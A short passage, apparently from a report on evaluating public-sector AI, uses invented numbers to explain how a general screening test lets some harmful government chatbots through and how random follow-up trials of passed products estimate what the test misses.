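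A general test used in this way will miss some problems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government department plans 40 chatbots, eight of which would seriously harm some group of users. A general test flags 12 of the 40, including six of the harmful ones. Trials of those 12 would find the six, and the department would save the cost of 28 other trials, but it would also release two harmful chatbots.

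To estimate how much the test misses, the department also has to run trials of some chatbots that passed. If it picked four of the 28 at random, it would have a 27% chance of including at least one of the two harmful ones, so it would need to repeat these checks over several rounds of projects. If it kept the general scores alongside the trial results, it would also build a record of how well the scores predict which products harm people.
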